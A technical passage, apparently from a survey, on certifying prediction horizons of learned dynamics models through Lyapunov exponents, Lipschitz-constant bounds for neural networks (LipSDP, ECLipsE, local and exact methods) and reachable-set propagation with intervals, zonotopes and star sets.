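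Larger systems are harder. The paper's version of Lorenz-96, a standard test system for weather forecasting methods, has 40 variables arranged in a ring. Two networks of different design both had relative squared errors of about 0.00001 after one step, and their forecasts stayed useful for similar times, with medians of 62–104 steps for one and 64–73 for the other. One network applied the same local rule at every position on the ring, and its derivatives gave roughly the right λ. The derivatives of the other, which had no such constraint, gave a λ about 3.4 times too large, so the computed horizon was about 3.4 times too short.

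To measure the effect of this mistake, the paper used each horizon to schedule new measurements under a fixed budget, with the same network making the forecasts both times. With the accurate horizon, the forecast exceeded its tolerance in a median of 10% of steps. The short horizon, which came from overestimating λ, raised that figure to 63% because frequent early measurements used up the budget and left none for the rest of the run. Underestimating λ would lead an engineer to trust forecasts that had already failed.

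That more dangerous error appeared in a 16-variable version with a controller. The forecasts lasted about as long as the computed horizon for a tolerance of 0.2, but only about 5% of the computed horizon for a tolerance of 0.01. The paper attributes this to extra stretching in the early steps, as with the pole in the previous section. Its formula for the horizon, ln(1/ε)/λ, may also be at fault. The formula makes sense if ε is the initial error. If ε is the tolerance, as it seems to be here, lowering it from 0.2 to 0.01 makes the computed horizon 2.9 times longer when it should become shorter.

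The same paper audits public world models, including TD-MPC2, a family of networks that predict a compressed state for control tasks. It computes λ from a network's derivatives and checks it against the measured divergence of rollouts on held-out data. The two agreed well where the network's dynamics amplify differences, with ratios between 0.83 and 1.02. The method gives no horizon where the dynamics contract, a sensible precaution because the real robot may still be unstable. Horizons did not become steadily more reliable as TD-MPC2 models got larger, though only one network of each size was tested.

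World models that work from images can have slow error growth and still predict badly. The paper trained three on pictures of a disc pushing a T-shaped block and measured the fraction of variance that their predictions left unexplained. Over the rollout, this fraction grew by a factor of 160 to 1,600 for one model, 1.1 to 1.6 for an ordinary image network, and at most 1.2 for a version of that network with built-in rotational symmetry. But the two models with slow error growth already had values between 1.7 and 2.2 after one step, and any value above 1 is worse than always predicting the average.

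### Training on whole rollouts

Ordinary training compares the network's prediction from a recorded state with the recorded next state. A multi-step loss starts at a recorded state, rolls the network out for K steps under the recorded actions, and adds up the errors at all K steps. Training adjusts the weights to reduce this sum, so the network learns to predict from its own slightly wrong predictions, which are the inputs it will get in use.

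Such a loss can distinguish models that look equally good after one step. If the real map is 1.1x, the models 1.11x and 1.1x + 0.01 are both off by 0.01 after one step from x = 1, so a one-step loss evaluated near x = 1 can hardly distinguish them. After ten steps, the first is off by 0.25 and the second by 0.16, because the first has the wrong stretching factor.

*Certified World Models* found this effect on the 40-variable system. After one-step training, a network had a relative squared error of about 0.0001 but the wrong Lyapunov exponents. A multi-step loss corrected the exponents, but only for the network with the ring's symmetry. Its 40 exponents matched the true ones with an R² between 0.982 and 0.995, where 1 is a perfect match. The unconstrained network, trained on the same data with the same loss, had an R² between −1.1 and −2.8, which is worse than predicting the average value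 for every exponent. With 10 to 20 variables, both networks succeeded.

Training on K-step rollouts takes K passes through the network for each example instead of one. Training also becomes erratic with long rollouts of a chaotic system, because the weight update contains the same product of stretching factors as the error.

A related method, called hallucination, feeds the network one of its own predicted states and trains it to output the recorded next state, so it learns to return to the recorded trajectory. But the real system, starting from the predicted state, would generally reach a different next state from the recorded one. The method therefore pushes the network towards contraction, which increases ε as described in the previous section.

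### Predicting several steps directly

*Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model* (Asadi, Kim and colleagues, 2019) describes a model made of H networks. Network h predicts the state h steps ahead from the starting state and the first h actions, so no network takes a predicted state as input. In a rollout, the first network predicts state 1, and the controller uses that prediction to choose action 2. The second network then predicts state 2 from the starting state and both actions. Errors can still spread through the controller, because a wrong prediction at step 3 may lead to a wrong action at step 4.

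The theoretical gain is in predicting total reward. With a one-step model, the error at each step also affects all later steps, so the bound counts it again at each later step, for a total of 28 one-step errors when H = 8. With a separate network for each jump length from 1 to 7 steps, the bound counts seven errors, one per jump. This is an advantage only if a jump's error grows slowly with its length.

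Asadi and colleagues tested the idea on a cart-pole, a two-link pendulum and a simulated lunar lander, with rollouts of up to 8 steps and 100 runs per setting. The direct model was more accurate than the one-step model at longer range, and controllers trained with its rollouts did at least as well on all three tasks. Training H networks takes H times as much computation, although the total running time in the experiments was always less than double. But the 500-step cart-pole benchmark would need 500 networks, the last of which would take 500 actions as input.

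### Matching the data to the current controller

In reinforcement learning, the controller changes throughout training, and so do the states it visits. A model trained equally on all past data uses much of its capacity to fit states that the current controller no longer reaches. In *Live in the Moment*, Wang, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2023) measured this effect in MBPO, a widely used model-based reinforcement learning method. The model's error was higher on data from the current controller than its average error on all the stored data, and training the model to convergence did not noticeably reduce its error on new data.

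Their remedy keeps a copy of every past controller. Before each round of model training, it compares the actions each old controller would choose with the current controller's, across all stored states. It weights each old controller's data in inverse proportion to this difference and always gives the current controller's data the largest weight. It then draws training examples according to these weights.

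With this change, the model's one-step error for the current controller fell on all three simulated robots tested, and its rollout error fell on a one-legged hopping robot. Controllers trained with it scored 3,641 on the hopper and 5,885 on a simulated humanoid, compared with 3,126 and 4,148 for standard MBPO. The hopper reached a score of 3,000 after about 30,000 environment steps, while other model-based methods needed almost 60,000. Simply giving older data less weight also helped, but raised the humanoid's score only to about 5,200.

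Reweighting increased training time on the humanoid only slightly, from 70.8 to 72.0 hours. The more serious drawback is weaker generalization, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge. A verifier would therefore have a smaller ε near the current controller's usual states and perhaps a larger one elsewhere. If the starting set X₀ includes unusual states, the reweighting can shorten the guaranteed horizon even though typical rollouts improve.

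### Lower average error and a worst-case bound

All these training methods reduce the average error over recorded data or over the states a controller tends to visit. A safety proof needs the largest error over a whole region, which can be much larger. Suppose a model is off by 0.0009 on 99.9% of a region and by 0.1 on the rest. Its average error is about 0.001. If 0.001 were the largest error, the previous section's formula would guarantee 25 steps for L = 1.1 and τ = 0.1. The largest error ε is actually 0.1, so the formula guarantees only one step.

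The direction of an error matters as well as its size. In one of the TD-MPC2 models, a walking robot, the directions in which differences grow at different rates are far from perpendicular, so an error can have a component in the fastest-growing part that is many times larger than the error itself. *Certified World Models* reports a median enlargement of 20.9 over 120 steps and 49.2 over 200. With λ = 0.1, factors of that size would shorten the horizon by 30 to 39 steps. The good agreement in the audit suggests that typical errors do not point in such directions, but a worst-case bound must still include the enlargement.

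Rare errors matter even more when a planner uses the model, because the planner searches for actions with good predicted results and can find ones whose results the model overestimates. In one experiment in the same paper, a simulated robot arm had to push a block to a target. The model predicted the block's position one step ahead to within about a centimetre, and block positions spanned 34 cm. But the planner never completed the task, whether it looked 3, 6 or 16 steps ahead. The paper attributes the failure to actions that the model wrongly predicted would reach the target. The researchers then trained five models and penalised plans for which the models' predictions differed, but success stayed at about 7%, the share of attempts in which the block starts close to its target.

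## Computing a Lipschitz bound for a neural network

The one-step error ε depends on the real system, but the Lipschitz constant L of f̂ depends only on the network's weights, so a verifier can bound it without collecting more data. The bound must not be below the true value, because underestimating L gives a horizon that is too long. Some methods take milliseconds but can overestimate L enormously, while others get much closer but run out of time or memory on large networks.

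### Multiplying the layers' norms

Each layer of a standard network multiplies its input by a weight matrix, adds a bias and applies an activation function to every entry. The bias shifts any two inputs equally, so it does not change the distance between them. Common activation functions, such as ReLU (which replaces negative numbers by zero) and tanh, have slopes between 0 and 1, so they never stretch a distance. That leaves the weight matrices W₀, …, W_ℓ. The spectral norm ‖W‖ of a matrix is the largest factor by which it stretches Euclidean length, so

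L ≤ ‖W₀‖ · ‖W₁‖ · … · ‖W_ℓ‖.

This product takes very little computation. It is exact only if each layer maps the direction it stretches most onto the direction the next layer stretches most, and all the neurons involved are active.

The network f̂(x) = relu(x) − relu(−x) equals x, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. Its first layer maps x to the pair (x, −x), and its second layer subtracts the second entry from the first after the relu. Each layer's weight matrix has a spectral norm of √2, so the product bound is 2. The network could reach a factor of 2 only if both neurons were active at once, but they never are. Over a 20-step rollout, an initial error stays the same size under the true constant but can grow 1,048,576-fold under the product bound. With a tolerance of 0.1 and a one-step error of 0.001, the guaranteed horizon is 100 steps using the true constant and 6 using the product bound.

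The product bound gets much looser with depth. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) reports a product of about 3 × 10¹⁰ for a random 30-layer network, while the norm of the network's gradient at the centre of the test region is 0.0015.

Many dynamics models predict the change in state, so that f̂(x) = x + g(x) for a network g. If L_g bounds the Lipschitz constant of g, the simplest bound for the whole model is 1 + L_g. This bound is never below 1, so it cannot show that a model is a contraction. For g(x) = −0.1x, the model multiplies every distance by 0.9, but the bound is 1.1.

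### Semidefinite programming

LipSDP, a method by Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, takes into account how the layers line up. Suppose a network has one hidden layer and two of its inputs differ by Δx. The inputs to the hidden neurons then differ by Δv = W₀Δx, the neurons' outputs by some Δh, and the network's outputs by W₁Δh. Because the activation's slope lies between 0 and 1, each Δhᵢ has the same sign as Δvᵢ and is no larger, so

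Δhᵢ(Δvᵢ − Δhᵢ) ≥ 0.

The verifier looks for a number ρ and a weight λᵢ ≥ 0 for each neuron such that, for all Δx and Δh,

‖W₁Δh‖² − ρ‖Δx‖² + 2Σλᵢ Δhᵢ(Δvᵢ − Δhᵢ) ≤ 0.

In the actual network the sum is never negative, so ‖W₁Δh‖² is at most ρ‖Δx‖² and L is at most √ρ. The left side is a quadratic expression in Δx and Δh. It stays at or below zero exactly when the matrix

[ −ρI, W₀ᵀT ; TW₀, W₁ᵀW₁ − 2T ]

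has no positive eigenvalue. Here the semicolon separates the rows, and T is the diagonal matrix of the weights λᵢ. Finding the smallest such ρ is a semidefinite program, a type of convex optimisation problem for which standard solvers find the global optimum. Deeper networks lead to a larger matrix with one block per layer.

For the network relu(x) − relu(x + 1), the product bound is again 2. With both weights λᵢ set to 1, the matrix inequality holds for ρ = 1, so LipSDP gives the bound L ≤ 1. This bound is exact because the slope is −1 for x between −1 and 0 and zero elsewhere. LipSDP improves on the product bound here because the inputs of the two neurons rise together and the output layer subtracts one neuron's output from the other's.

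However, LipSDP still gives 2 for relu(x) − relu(−x), because its slope condition applies to each neuron separately and so does not exclude the case in which both neurons have slope 1.

Fazlyab and colleagues also proposed a version that adds a condition for every pair of neurons, on the grounds that all neurons apply the same function, but this condition can fail. For example, if one ReLU neuron's input rises from 0 to 1 and another's rises from −1 to 0, both inputs rise by 1 but only the first neuron's output changes. The condition requires (Δh₁ − Δh₂)(Δv₁ − Δv₂ − Δh₁ + Δh₂) to be at least zero, but here it is −1. A bound that relies on pair conditions may therefore be too low. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) restates the theorem with the diagonal T used above, which is sound.

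For one hidden layer, the version with one weight per neuron took 5 seconds for 500 neurons and 735 seconds for 3,000, so six times the width took about 140 times as long. To handle deep networks, Fazlyab and colleagues cut them into five-layer pieces and multiplied the pieces' bounds, which brings back some of the looseness of the product bound. With 100 neurons per layer, this took 20 seconds for 5 layers and 708 seconds for 500. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the computation needed for an uncut network grows polynomially with depth, not exponentially as Xu and Sivaranjani say. The growth is still steep enough to make the uncut problem impractical for many real networks.

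### Faster methods for deep networks

Each layer of a network interacts only with its neighbours, so most of LipSDP's large matrix is zero. *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (Xue, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) uses this pattern to split the matrix constraint into smaller ones without losing accuracy. ECLipsE solves one small semidefinite program per layer, in order, so its running time grows only linearly with depth. Its fast variants replace these programs with formulas, which usually gives a looser bound. EP-LipSDP finds the same optimum as LipSDP with a solver that needs less memory.

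Wang, Seiler and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems*, compared these methods inside feedback loops, on a laptop with 16 GB of memory. Each loop consisted of a known linear system, a network and a bounded uncertainty. They bounded the loop's incremental gain, which is the largest factor by which a difference between two disturbances can grow on its way to the output, measured over the whole run. In the table, the first figure in each pair comes from reducing the network to a single Lipschitz number. The second comes from their new method, which passes matrices from the network's analysis to the loop's, so that the loop's analysis can account for which directions the network amplifies.

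| Network bound | 20 layers | 100 layers | 5,000 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EP-LipSDP | 7.40 / 6.51 | 7.35 / 6.49 | out of memory |
| ECLipsE | 7.86 / 6.88 | 7.67 / 6.74 | over an hour |
| ECLipsE-GC (formulas only) | 9.28 / 7.75 | 9.47 / 7.88 | 7.61 / 6.92 |
| Whole loop as one program | 6.48 | out of memory | out of memory |

At 20 and 100 layers, the new method with the loosest network bound in the table does about as well as a single Lipschitz number from a method that takes much more computation. The difference is larger in a spacecraft docking example, where the whole-loop program gives a gain of 1.15, the new method gives 1.23 to 1.48, and single Lipschitz numbers give 1.79 to 2.10. A single number doesn't capture how the effects of the network and the rest of the loop may partly cancel.

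The same mathematics applies to a learned model of the form Ax + g(x), where A is a matrix and g is a network, provided that A is stable on its own. It does not apply to x + g(x), because the slope conditions allow every neuron to be off at once. The model would then leave x unchanged, so the distance between two trajectories would not shrink.

### Bounds that hold in one region

A Lipschitz bound over all possible inputs includes states that the machine never visits. A local bound covers only a chosen region and can be computed from the Jacobian of f̂, the matrix of partial derivatives of each output with respect to each input. Over a convex region, the Lipschitz constant is the largest norm of the Jacobian, so any upper bound on that norm over the region is a local Lipschitz bound.

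The first step is to bound the inputs each neuron can receive from the region, which tools such as CROWN can do. A ReLU neuron has slope 1 if its input stays positive and slope 0 if its input stays negative. A tanh neuron whose input stays between 2 and 3 has a slope between 0.010 and 0.071. The verifier then combines these slope ranges with the weights. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) starts from the Jacobian of the last layer and multiplies in the earlier layers one at a time, keeping upper and lower bounds on the product. Xu and Sivaranjani instead use the narrower slope ranges in a layer-by-layer version of LipSDP.

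The method's formula for tanh is wrong when zero lies inside the input range. It uses the slope at the end of the range nearer to zero. For inputs between −1 and 2, this gives 0.42, but the largest slope is 1, at zero. The method's general rule, which takes the largest slope anywhere in the range, is correct.

For the 30-layer network, their bound fell by many orders of magnitude as the region shrank and came close to 0.0015, the gradient norm at the centre. In another comparison, their local bound was more than 10⁷ times smaller than one from LipSDP, but the LipSDP bound holds for all inputs and theirs holds only within a ball of radius 1. Both networks were random. An accurate dynamics model with a short time step has a Jacobian close to the identity matrix, so restricting the region will usually help far less.

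Even a modest improvement in the Lipschitz bound can matter in a rollout. For the earlier one-dimensional map that stretches distances by 2 in some places and by 1.03 elsewhere, a single constant of 2 guarantees only 6 steps. If the verifier can show that the states cross the steep part only every tenth step, the recursion can use a separate constant Lₜ for each step. It then becomes e(t+1) ≤ Lₜe(t) + ε and guarantees 26 steps.

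A local bound is valid only for its own region, so the verifier must recompute it as the reachable set moves. Like the region for ε, this region must contain the real state, so at step t the verifier needs a convex region that contains the predicted reachable set with a margin of e(t) on every side. A larger e(t) makes the region larger, which can raise Lₜ and therefore e(t+1).

### The exact constant

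Virmaux and Scaman (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, proved that computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for a ReLU network with one hidden layer. According to *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025), even approximating the constant within any fixed factor is NP-hard for networks with two hidden layers. Since LipSDP runs in polynomial time, for any fixed factor there must be networks on which its bound is off by more than that factor, unless P = NP.

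Computing the Lipschitz constant of a deep network remains hard even when the network has only one input. *APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs* (2026) shows this with a network that encodes the problem of setting n true-or-false variables to satisfy as many conditions as possible. The network divides its input line into 2ⁿ intervals, one for each setting, and the slope on each interval is proportional to the number of conditions that the setting satisfies. Finding the steepest interval therefore means finding the best setting, and even getting within about 5% of the best is NP-hard.

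These are worst-case results, and small networks can be manageable. A ReLU network consists of linear pieces, and its Lipschitz constant is the largest matrix norm among them. A network with four inputs and one hidden layer of 100 neurons has at most about 4.1 million pieces, few enough for a computer to check them all. *ExLipBaB* (Splittgerber, 2026) avoids checking every piece by repeatedly dividing the input region and discarding parts whose upper bound is below a value already found elsewhere. For relu(x) − relu(−x), a single division at zero gives the exact constant of 1. The running time is exponential in the worst case, but the user can stop the search at any point and still have valid upper and lower bounds.

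### Choosing the norm

A map that stretches distances in a standard norm can still be a contraction in a weighted one. For example, the linear map that sends (x₁, x₂) to (0.8x₁ + 0.5x₂, 0.8x₂) has a Lipschitz constant L of 1.3 in the maximum norm and 1.09 in the Euclidean norm. Suppose we instead measure a difference by the larger of |x₁| and 5|x₂|. If this weighted length is 1, then |x₁| is at most 1 and |x₂| is at most 0.2. After one step, the first entry is at most 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.9 in absolute value, and five times the second is at most 0.8, so L is 0.9 in the weighted norm.

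For example, the difference (1, 1) becomes (1.3, 0.8), so its largest entry grows from 1 to 1.3. Its weighted length falls from 5 to 4 because the second entry, which drives later growth in the first, has shrunk.

Suppose the model's one-step error is at most 0.001 in each entry and the tolerance is 0.1 in each. With L = 1.3, the error is guaranteed to stay within tolerance for 13 steps. In the weighted norm, where L = 0.9, the one-step error can be as large as 0.005, but the total never exceeds 0.005/(1 − 0.9) = 0.05, so the guarantee holds for any number of steps. The weighted norm gives the longer horizon because changing the norm multiplies the error by 5 only once, while an L above 1 multiplies it at every step.

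Weighted Euclidean norms have the form √(xᵀPx), where P is a symmetric matrix with positive eigenvalues. To use one, the verifier writes P as RᵀR, multiplies the network's first weight matrix by R⁻¹ on the right and its last by R on the left, and then applies any of the Euclidean methods. For a linear map, some weighted norm gives L below 1 exactly when every eigenvalue of the map is smaller than 1 in absolute value. A nonlinear model needs a single P that works at every state in the region, and such a P may not exist.

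No choice of norm makes an unstable system contract. For the falling pole with its cart held still, a norm that weights the angle 5.53 times as much as the angular velocity lowers L from 1.61 to 1.11, which is the pole's actual long-run growth factor. The guaranteed horizon rises only from 8 steps to 10, because the new norm also gives more weight to errors in the angle.

Some networks predict a rate of change, dx/dt = g(x), instead of the next state. A Lipschitz constant of g is then a poor guide, because it ignores signs. For dx/dt = −x it is 1, which would allow distances to grow like eᵗ, although they actually shrink like e⁻ᵗ. The matrix measure, or logarithmic norm, keeps the sign. For a matrix A it is

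μ(A) = lim (‖I + hA‖ − 1)/h as h → 0 from above,

and it can be negative. In the maximum norm, one computes it by adding each row's diagonal entry to the absolute values of the row's other entries and taking the largest result. If μ(J) is at most μ for every Jacobian J of g in a convex region, two trajectories that stay in the region separate by a factor of at most e^{μt} in time t. The bound is one-sided because it limits how fast trajectories separate but not how fast they approach each other.

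The continuous-time version of the two-dimensional example has the matrix [−2, 5 ; 0, −2], and a time step of 0.1 gives the map above. The matrix measure μ is 3 in the ordinary maximum norm and −1 in the weighted one. If the network's rate of change is off by at most δ in the weighted norm, the prediction error never exceeds δ/|μ|, which equals δ because μ = −1 in that norm.

### Networks with a built-in limit

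An engineer can also choose a bound on L before training. Spectral normalisation divides each weight matrix by its spectral norm, which makes the product bound 1, and a final scaling can change this to any other value. The bound then needs no further computation, but the network can represent fewer functions.

Limiting the norm of every layer severely restricts the functions a ReLU network can represent. For example, the function |x|, which describes a coordinate that reflects off a wall, has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so an overall limit of 1 should allow it. But in a network with one hidden layer and both spectral norms at most 1, the sizes of the downward slope left of zero and the upward slope right of it can add up to at most 1, because different neurons produce them. The best approximation of |x| such a network can make between −1 and 1 is |x|/2 + 0.25, which is off by 0.25 at −1, 0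 and 1. Splittgerber points to proofs that ReLU networks with a limit on every layer cannot approximate some functions that satisfy the overall limit.

Sorting activations avoid this loss. MinMax sorts a pair of numbers, which preserves the pair's length. A network can send x to (x, −x)/√2, sort the pair, subtract the smaller number from the larger and divide by √2. This gives exactly |x|, and both weight matrices have norm 1. *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025) describes a ReLU with a trainable upper limit. Its output is constant above the limit as well as below zero, so more neurons have slope 0 in a given region and the local bound is tighter. For transformers, *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) calls limiting the Lipschitz constant an open research problem.

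Penalising large Jacobians during training is a gentler alternative. Xu and Sivaranjani trained two classifiers of handwritten digits, one with such a penalty and one without. Both reached at least 98% accuracy, and the penalised network had lower Lipschitz bounds. A dynamics model's Lipschitz constant can't be reduced as freely, because limiting it to less than the real system's constant raises ε. For models of the form x + g(x), the engineer can limit g alone, in a norm that suits the system. To model the falling pole, g needs a Lipschitz constant of 0.61 in the maximum norm but only 0.11 in the weighted norm.

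### Which bound to use for a rollout

If a controller is in the loop, every method should run on the combined network f̂(x, π(x)), because separate bounds for the model and the controller don't account for partial cancellation between them. The product of spectral norms is worth computing first, in a norm chosen from the model's Jacobian at a typical state. If the resulting horizon is as long as the claim requires, no other method is necessary. Otherwise, a layer-by-layer method such as ECLipsE suits most deep networks, while full LipSDP or an exact search may be feasible for a small network. Local bounds take more computation, because the verifier must compute a new one at every step, but they are useful when most of the rollout is far from the steep parts of the model.

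The verifier can also treat several steps of the model as one deep network. Ten steps of the two-dimensional example above shrink every distance to at most 0.78 times its original size in the maximum norm, although a single step can stretch a distance by a factor of 1.3. The verifier can then prove long-run contraction without finding a weighted norm, but it needs a separate bound for the growth within the ten steps.

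Sampling gradients takes little compute but cannot replace any of these bounds. The largest Jacobian norm among randomly chosen states is only a lower bound on L, because the network may be steeper at a state that was not sampled. For example, the network relu(x) − relu(x + 1) has zero slope on all but 1/2,000 of the input range from −1,000 to 1,000. A thousand random samples miss the steep part with a probability of 61%, and the estimate of L is then 0 instead of 1. CLEVER, which extrapolates from sampled gradients using extreme value theory, also gives no guarantee.

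The samples are still useful as a check on the other methods. If the sampled value gives too short a horizon, no tighter bound on L over the same region and in the same norm will help, so the engineer has to change the norm, the region, the controller or the model. If the sampled value is close to the proven upper bound, a more computationally intensive method can tighten that bound only slightly.

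Even as a lower estimate, a sampled gradient is reliable only where each activation function has a well-defined slope. At x = 0, automatic differentiation of relu(x) − relu(−x) returns 0 if the software uses 0 as the slope of ReLU at zero, and 2 if it uses 1. The true slope of the expression is 1. Splittgerber notes that random samples almost never land on such a point, but an engineer who checks the gradient at an equilibrium placed at zero may hit one every time.

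## Propagating sets of states through a neural network

A bound based on the Lipschitz constant applies the network's largest stretching factor in every direction and at every state. Set propagation computes where the whole starting set goes. For example, the map that sends (x₁, x₂) to (1.1x₁, 0.5x₂) has L = 1.1 in the maximum norm. If both coordinates start between −1 and 1, the Lipschitz bound allows x₂ to reach 1.1 after one step, but x₂ can only reach 0.5. If the unsafe set begins at x₂ = 0.8, set propagation can therefore prove safety when the Lipschitz bound cannot.

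### The same map under different methods

How tightly the verifier can bound the output depends on how it describes the set. For z between −1 and 2, the map y = relu(z) − z is 0 when z is positive and −z when z is negative, so its true range is 0 to 1. Every input is within 1.5 of the midpoint z = 0.5, where y = 0, so the map's Lipschitz constant of 1 gives a range of −1.5 to 1.5.

Interval arithmetic bounds each term separately. Since relu(z) lies between 0 and 2 and −z between −2 and 1, their sum lies between −2 and 3. This interval is even wider than the Lipschitz bound, because the lower limit of −2 would require z to be 2 while relu(z) is 0.

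A zonotope relaxation encloses relu(z) between two parallel lines, 2z/3 and 2z/3 + 2/3. The output y = relu(z) − z then lies between −z/3 and −z/3 + 2/3, so its computed range is −2/3 to 1. Linear bounds with separate slopes keep the upper line but use z as the lower line. Since relu(z) ≥ z, this gives y ≥ 0, and the computed range is exactly 0 to 1.

Such cancellation is common in dynamics models that predict a change and add it to the state. In the previous section's example, the model was x + g(x) with g(x) = −0.1x. For x between −1 and 1, interval arithmetic gives a range of −1.1 to 1.1, so the computed set grows even though the true set shrinks to between −0.9 and 0.9.

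### Intervals

An interval method stores a lower and an upper limit for each variable, so the set is a box with centre c and a vector r of half-widths. An affine layer Wx + b moves the centre to Wc + b and changes the half-widths to |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. ReLU, tanh and the sigmoid never decrease as their input increases, so the method applies them to both limits. Each layer takes two matrix-vector products, so propagating the box takes about twice the computation of running the network once.

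A box does not capture dependence between variables. If x₁ and x₂ are always equal and lie between −1 and 1, their difference is always zero, but interval arithmetic gives a range of −2 to 2.

Derivatives can recover some of this dependence. The slope of y = relu(z) − z is always −1 or 0, so y never rises as z rises, and its values at the ends of z's range are its exact bounds. *Reachability analysis of neural networks using mixed monotonicity* (Meyer, 2021) applies a general form of this argument to each partial network within the full one and intersects the resulting boxes. The method works with any activation function that has a finite Lipschitz constant, if the user supplies its derivative and the points where the derivative is largest and smallest.

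### Zonotopes

A zonotope stores a centre c and a list of vectors g₁, …, g_k, called generators. It contains all points

c + β₁g₁ + … + β_k g_k, with every β between −1 and 1.

A zonotope represents a starting box with one generator per variable. Variables that share a coefficient β vary together, so the zonotope preserves linear dependence between them. For example, if x₁ and x₂ both equal β₁, their computed difference is exactly zero. An affine layer multiplies the centre and all generators by W and adds b to the centre, which introduces no approximation error.

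The verifier first bounds a ReLU neuron's input v by its centre value plus or minus the sum of the absolute values of its generator entries. If v is never negative, the neuron leaves it unchanged, and if v is never positive, the output is zero. A neuron is unstable if its input ranges from −p to q, with p and q both positive. Its output then lies between the parallel lines sv and sv + sp, where s = q/(p + q). The verifier multiplies the neuron's centre value and generator entries by s and adds sp/2 to the centre value. It also appends a new generator with sp/2 in that neuron's position and zeros elsewhere.

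In the example, z = 0.5 + 1.5β₁ and relu(z) becomes 2/3 + β₁ + β₂/3, so y = 1/6 − β₁/2 + β₂/3. The new factor β₂ gives the position of relu(z) between the two lines. The value of z determines this position, but in the zonotope β₂ varies independently of z, so the lower limit on y is −2/3 instead of 0.

Each unstable neuron adds a generator, so later layers take longer to process. For m layers of n neurons, the total work grows at most in proportion to m²n³.

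A zonotope can also be looser than a box. For relu(x) − relu(−x) with x between −1 and 1, the box gives the exact range of −1 to 1, while the zonotope gives −1.5 to 1.5 because it treats the two neurons' errors as independent. Since both sets contain every reachable output, a verifier can compute both and keep the overlap.

### Polynomial zonotopes

Polynomial zonotopes can also describe curved sets. In the definition used by Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, such a set consists of the points

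c + Σᵢ (α₁^{E₁ᵢ} · … · α_p^{E_pᵢ}) Gᵢ + Σⱼ βⱼ Hⱼ,

where every α and β lies between −1 and 1, and the exponents E are whole numbers. The Gᵢ and Hⱼ are vectors. The α factors record how the variables depend on each other, and the β factors stand for independent errors. With one factor α, for instance, the set of points (α, α²) is an arc of a parabola, which a zonotope could only enclose in a wider shape.

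Affine layers are again exact, and so are sums and products. For an activation function such as the sigmoid, the verifier bounds the neuron's input between m − w and m + w and replaces the function with a polynomial on that range. It then adds the polynomial's largest error as a new independent term. The same method works for a ReLU, although its kink makes it harder to fit. Products quickly increase the number of terms, so a tool has to cap the degree and the number of generators and enclose the rest in a simpler set.

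Most tools use a Taylor polynomial, which is very accurate near the centre of the range but can fail over a wide range. The sigmoid is smooth for all real inputs but becomes infinite at the complex numbers ±πi, so its Taylor series around zero converges only for inputs of size less than π. For inputs between −4 and 4, Xie and Alanwar report that the degree-10 Taylor polynomial has a maximum error of 3.46, although the sigmoid only takes values between 0 and 1. At degree 64, the maximum error is 1.6 million. A degree-10 Chebyshev polynomial, which fits the whole range, has a maximum error of 0.00044.

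The Taylor series converges over a smaller range when the sigmoid is steeper. If a controller switches between two modes through a sigmoid of 10x, the series at the switching point converges only within about 0.31 of that point. The choice between Taylor and Chebyshev polynomials matters much less for other dynamics. Both methods give identical sets when the dynamics are polynomial, and for sines, cosines and exponentials the Chebyshev method can handle sets at most about twice as wide as the Taylor method can.

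### Star sets and hybrid zonotopes

A star set is defined by a centre c, vectors v₁, …, v_k and a list of linear inequalities. It contains the points c + α₁v₁ + … + α_k v_k whose coefficients α₁, …, α_k satisfy the inequalities. An affine layer changes only the centre and the vectors, as with a zonotope.

The inequalities allow an exact treatment of ReLU. For an unstable neuron, the verifier splits the star into the part where v ≥ 0, which it leaves unchanged, and the part where v ≤ 0, in which it sets the neuron's output to zero. Each split can double the number of stars, so 20 unstable neurons can produce about a million. The approximate method keeps a single star. It adds a variable h for the neuron's output and the inequalities

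h ≥ 0, h ≥ v and h ≤ s(v + p),

which describe the smallest triangle that contains the ReLU curve between −p and q. On relu(z) − z, the triangle gives the exact range of 0 to 1.

Finding the range of a neuron's input now requires two linear programs, one for each limit, which grow as the star gains variables and inequalities. The triangle also includes points that are not on the ReLU curve, and the verifier chooses each neuron's triangle independently of the other neurons in the layer. In *Reachability Analysis of a General Class of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues (2022) still use star sets as their tool's default for ordinary layers, citing earlier results that star sets are faster and tighter than zonotopes.

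Hybrid zonotopes avoid the doubling by adding factors that can take only two values, one for each side of a ReLU. According to *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026), the complexity of the exact set grows only in proportion to the number of unstable neurons. But checking whether this set overlaps the unsafe set means searching over the two-valued factors, which can still take exponential time. The paper therefore also presents a version that replaces the two-valued factors with triangles. In *Efficient Reachability Analysis for Convolutional Neural Networks Using Hybrid Zonotopes* (2025), a parameter between 0 and 1 controls the trade-off between accuracy and computation, with 0 giving the exact ReLU.

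### Linear bound propagation

For each output of the network, CROWN computes a lower and an upper bound that are linear functions of the input. It finds these bounds in a backward pass from the output to the input.

Suppose the last layer computes y = Λh + d, with h = relu(v) and v = Wx + b. To bound y from above, the verifier replaces each hᵢ by a line. It uses the line above the ReLU curve if the coefficient Λᵢ is positive and a line below the curve if it is negative, because a negative coefficient turns a lower bound into an upper one. Let the diagonal matrix S hold the slopes of the chosen lines and the vector a their offsets. Then

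y ≤ ΛSWx + ΛSb + Λa + d.

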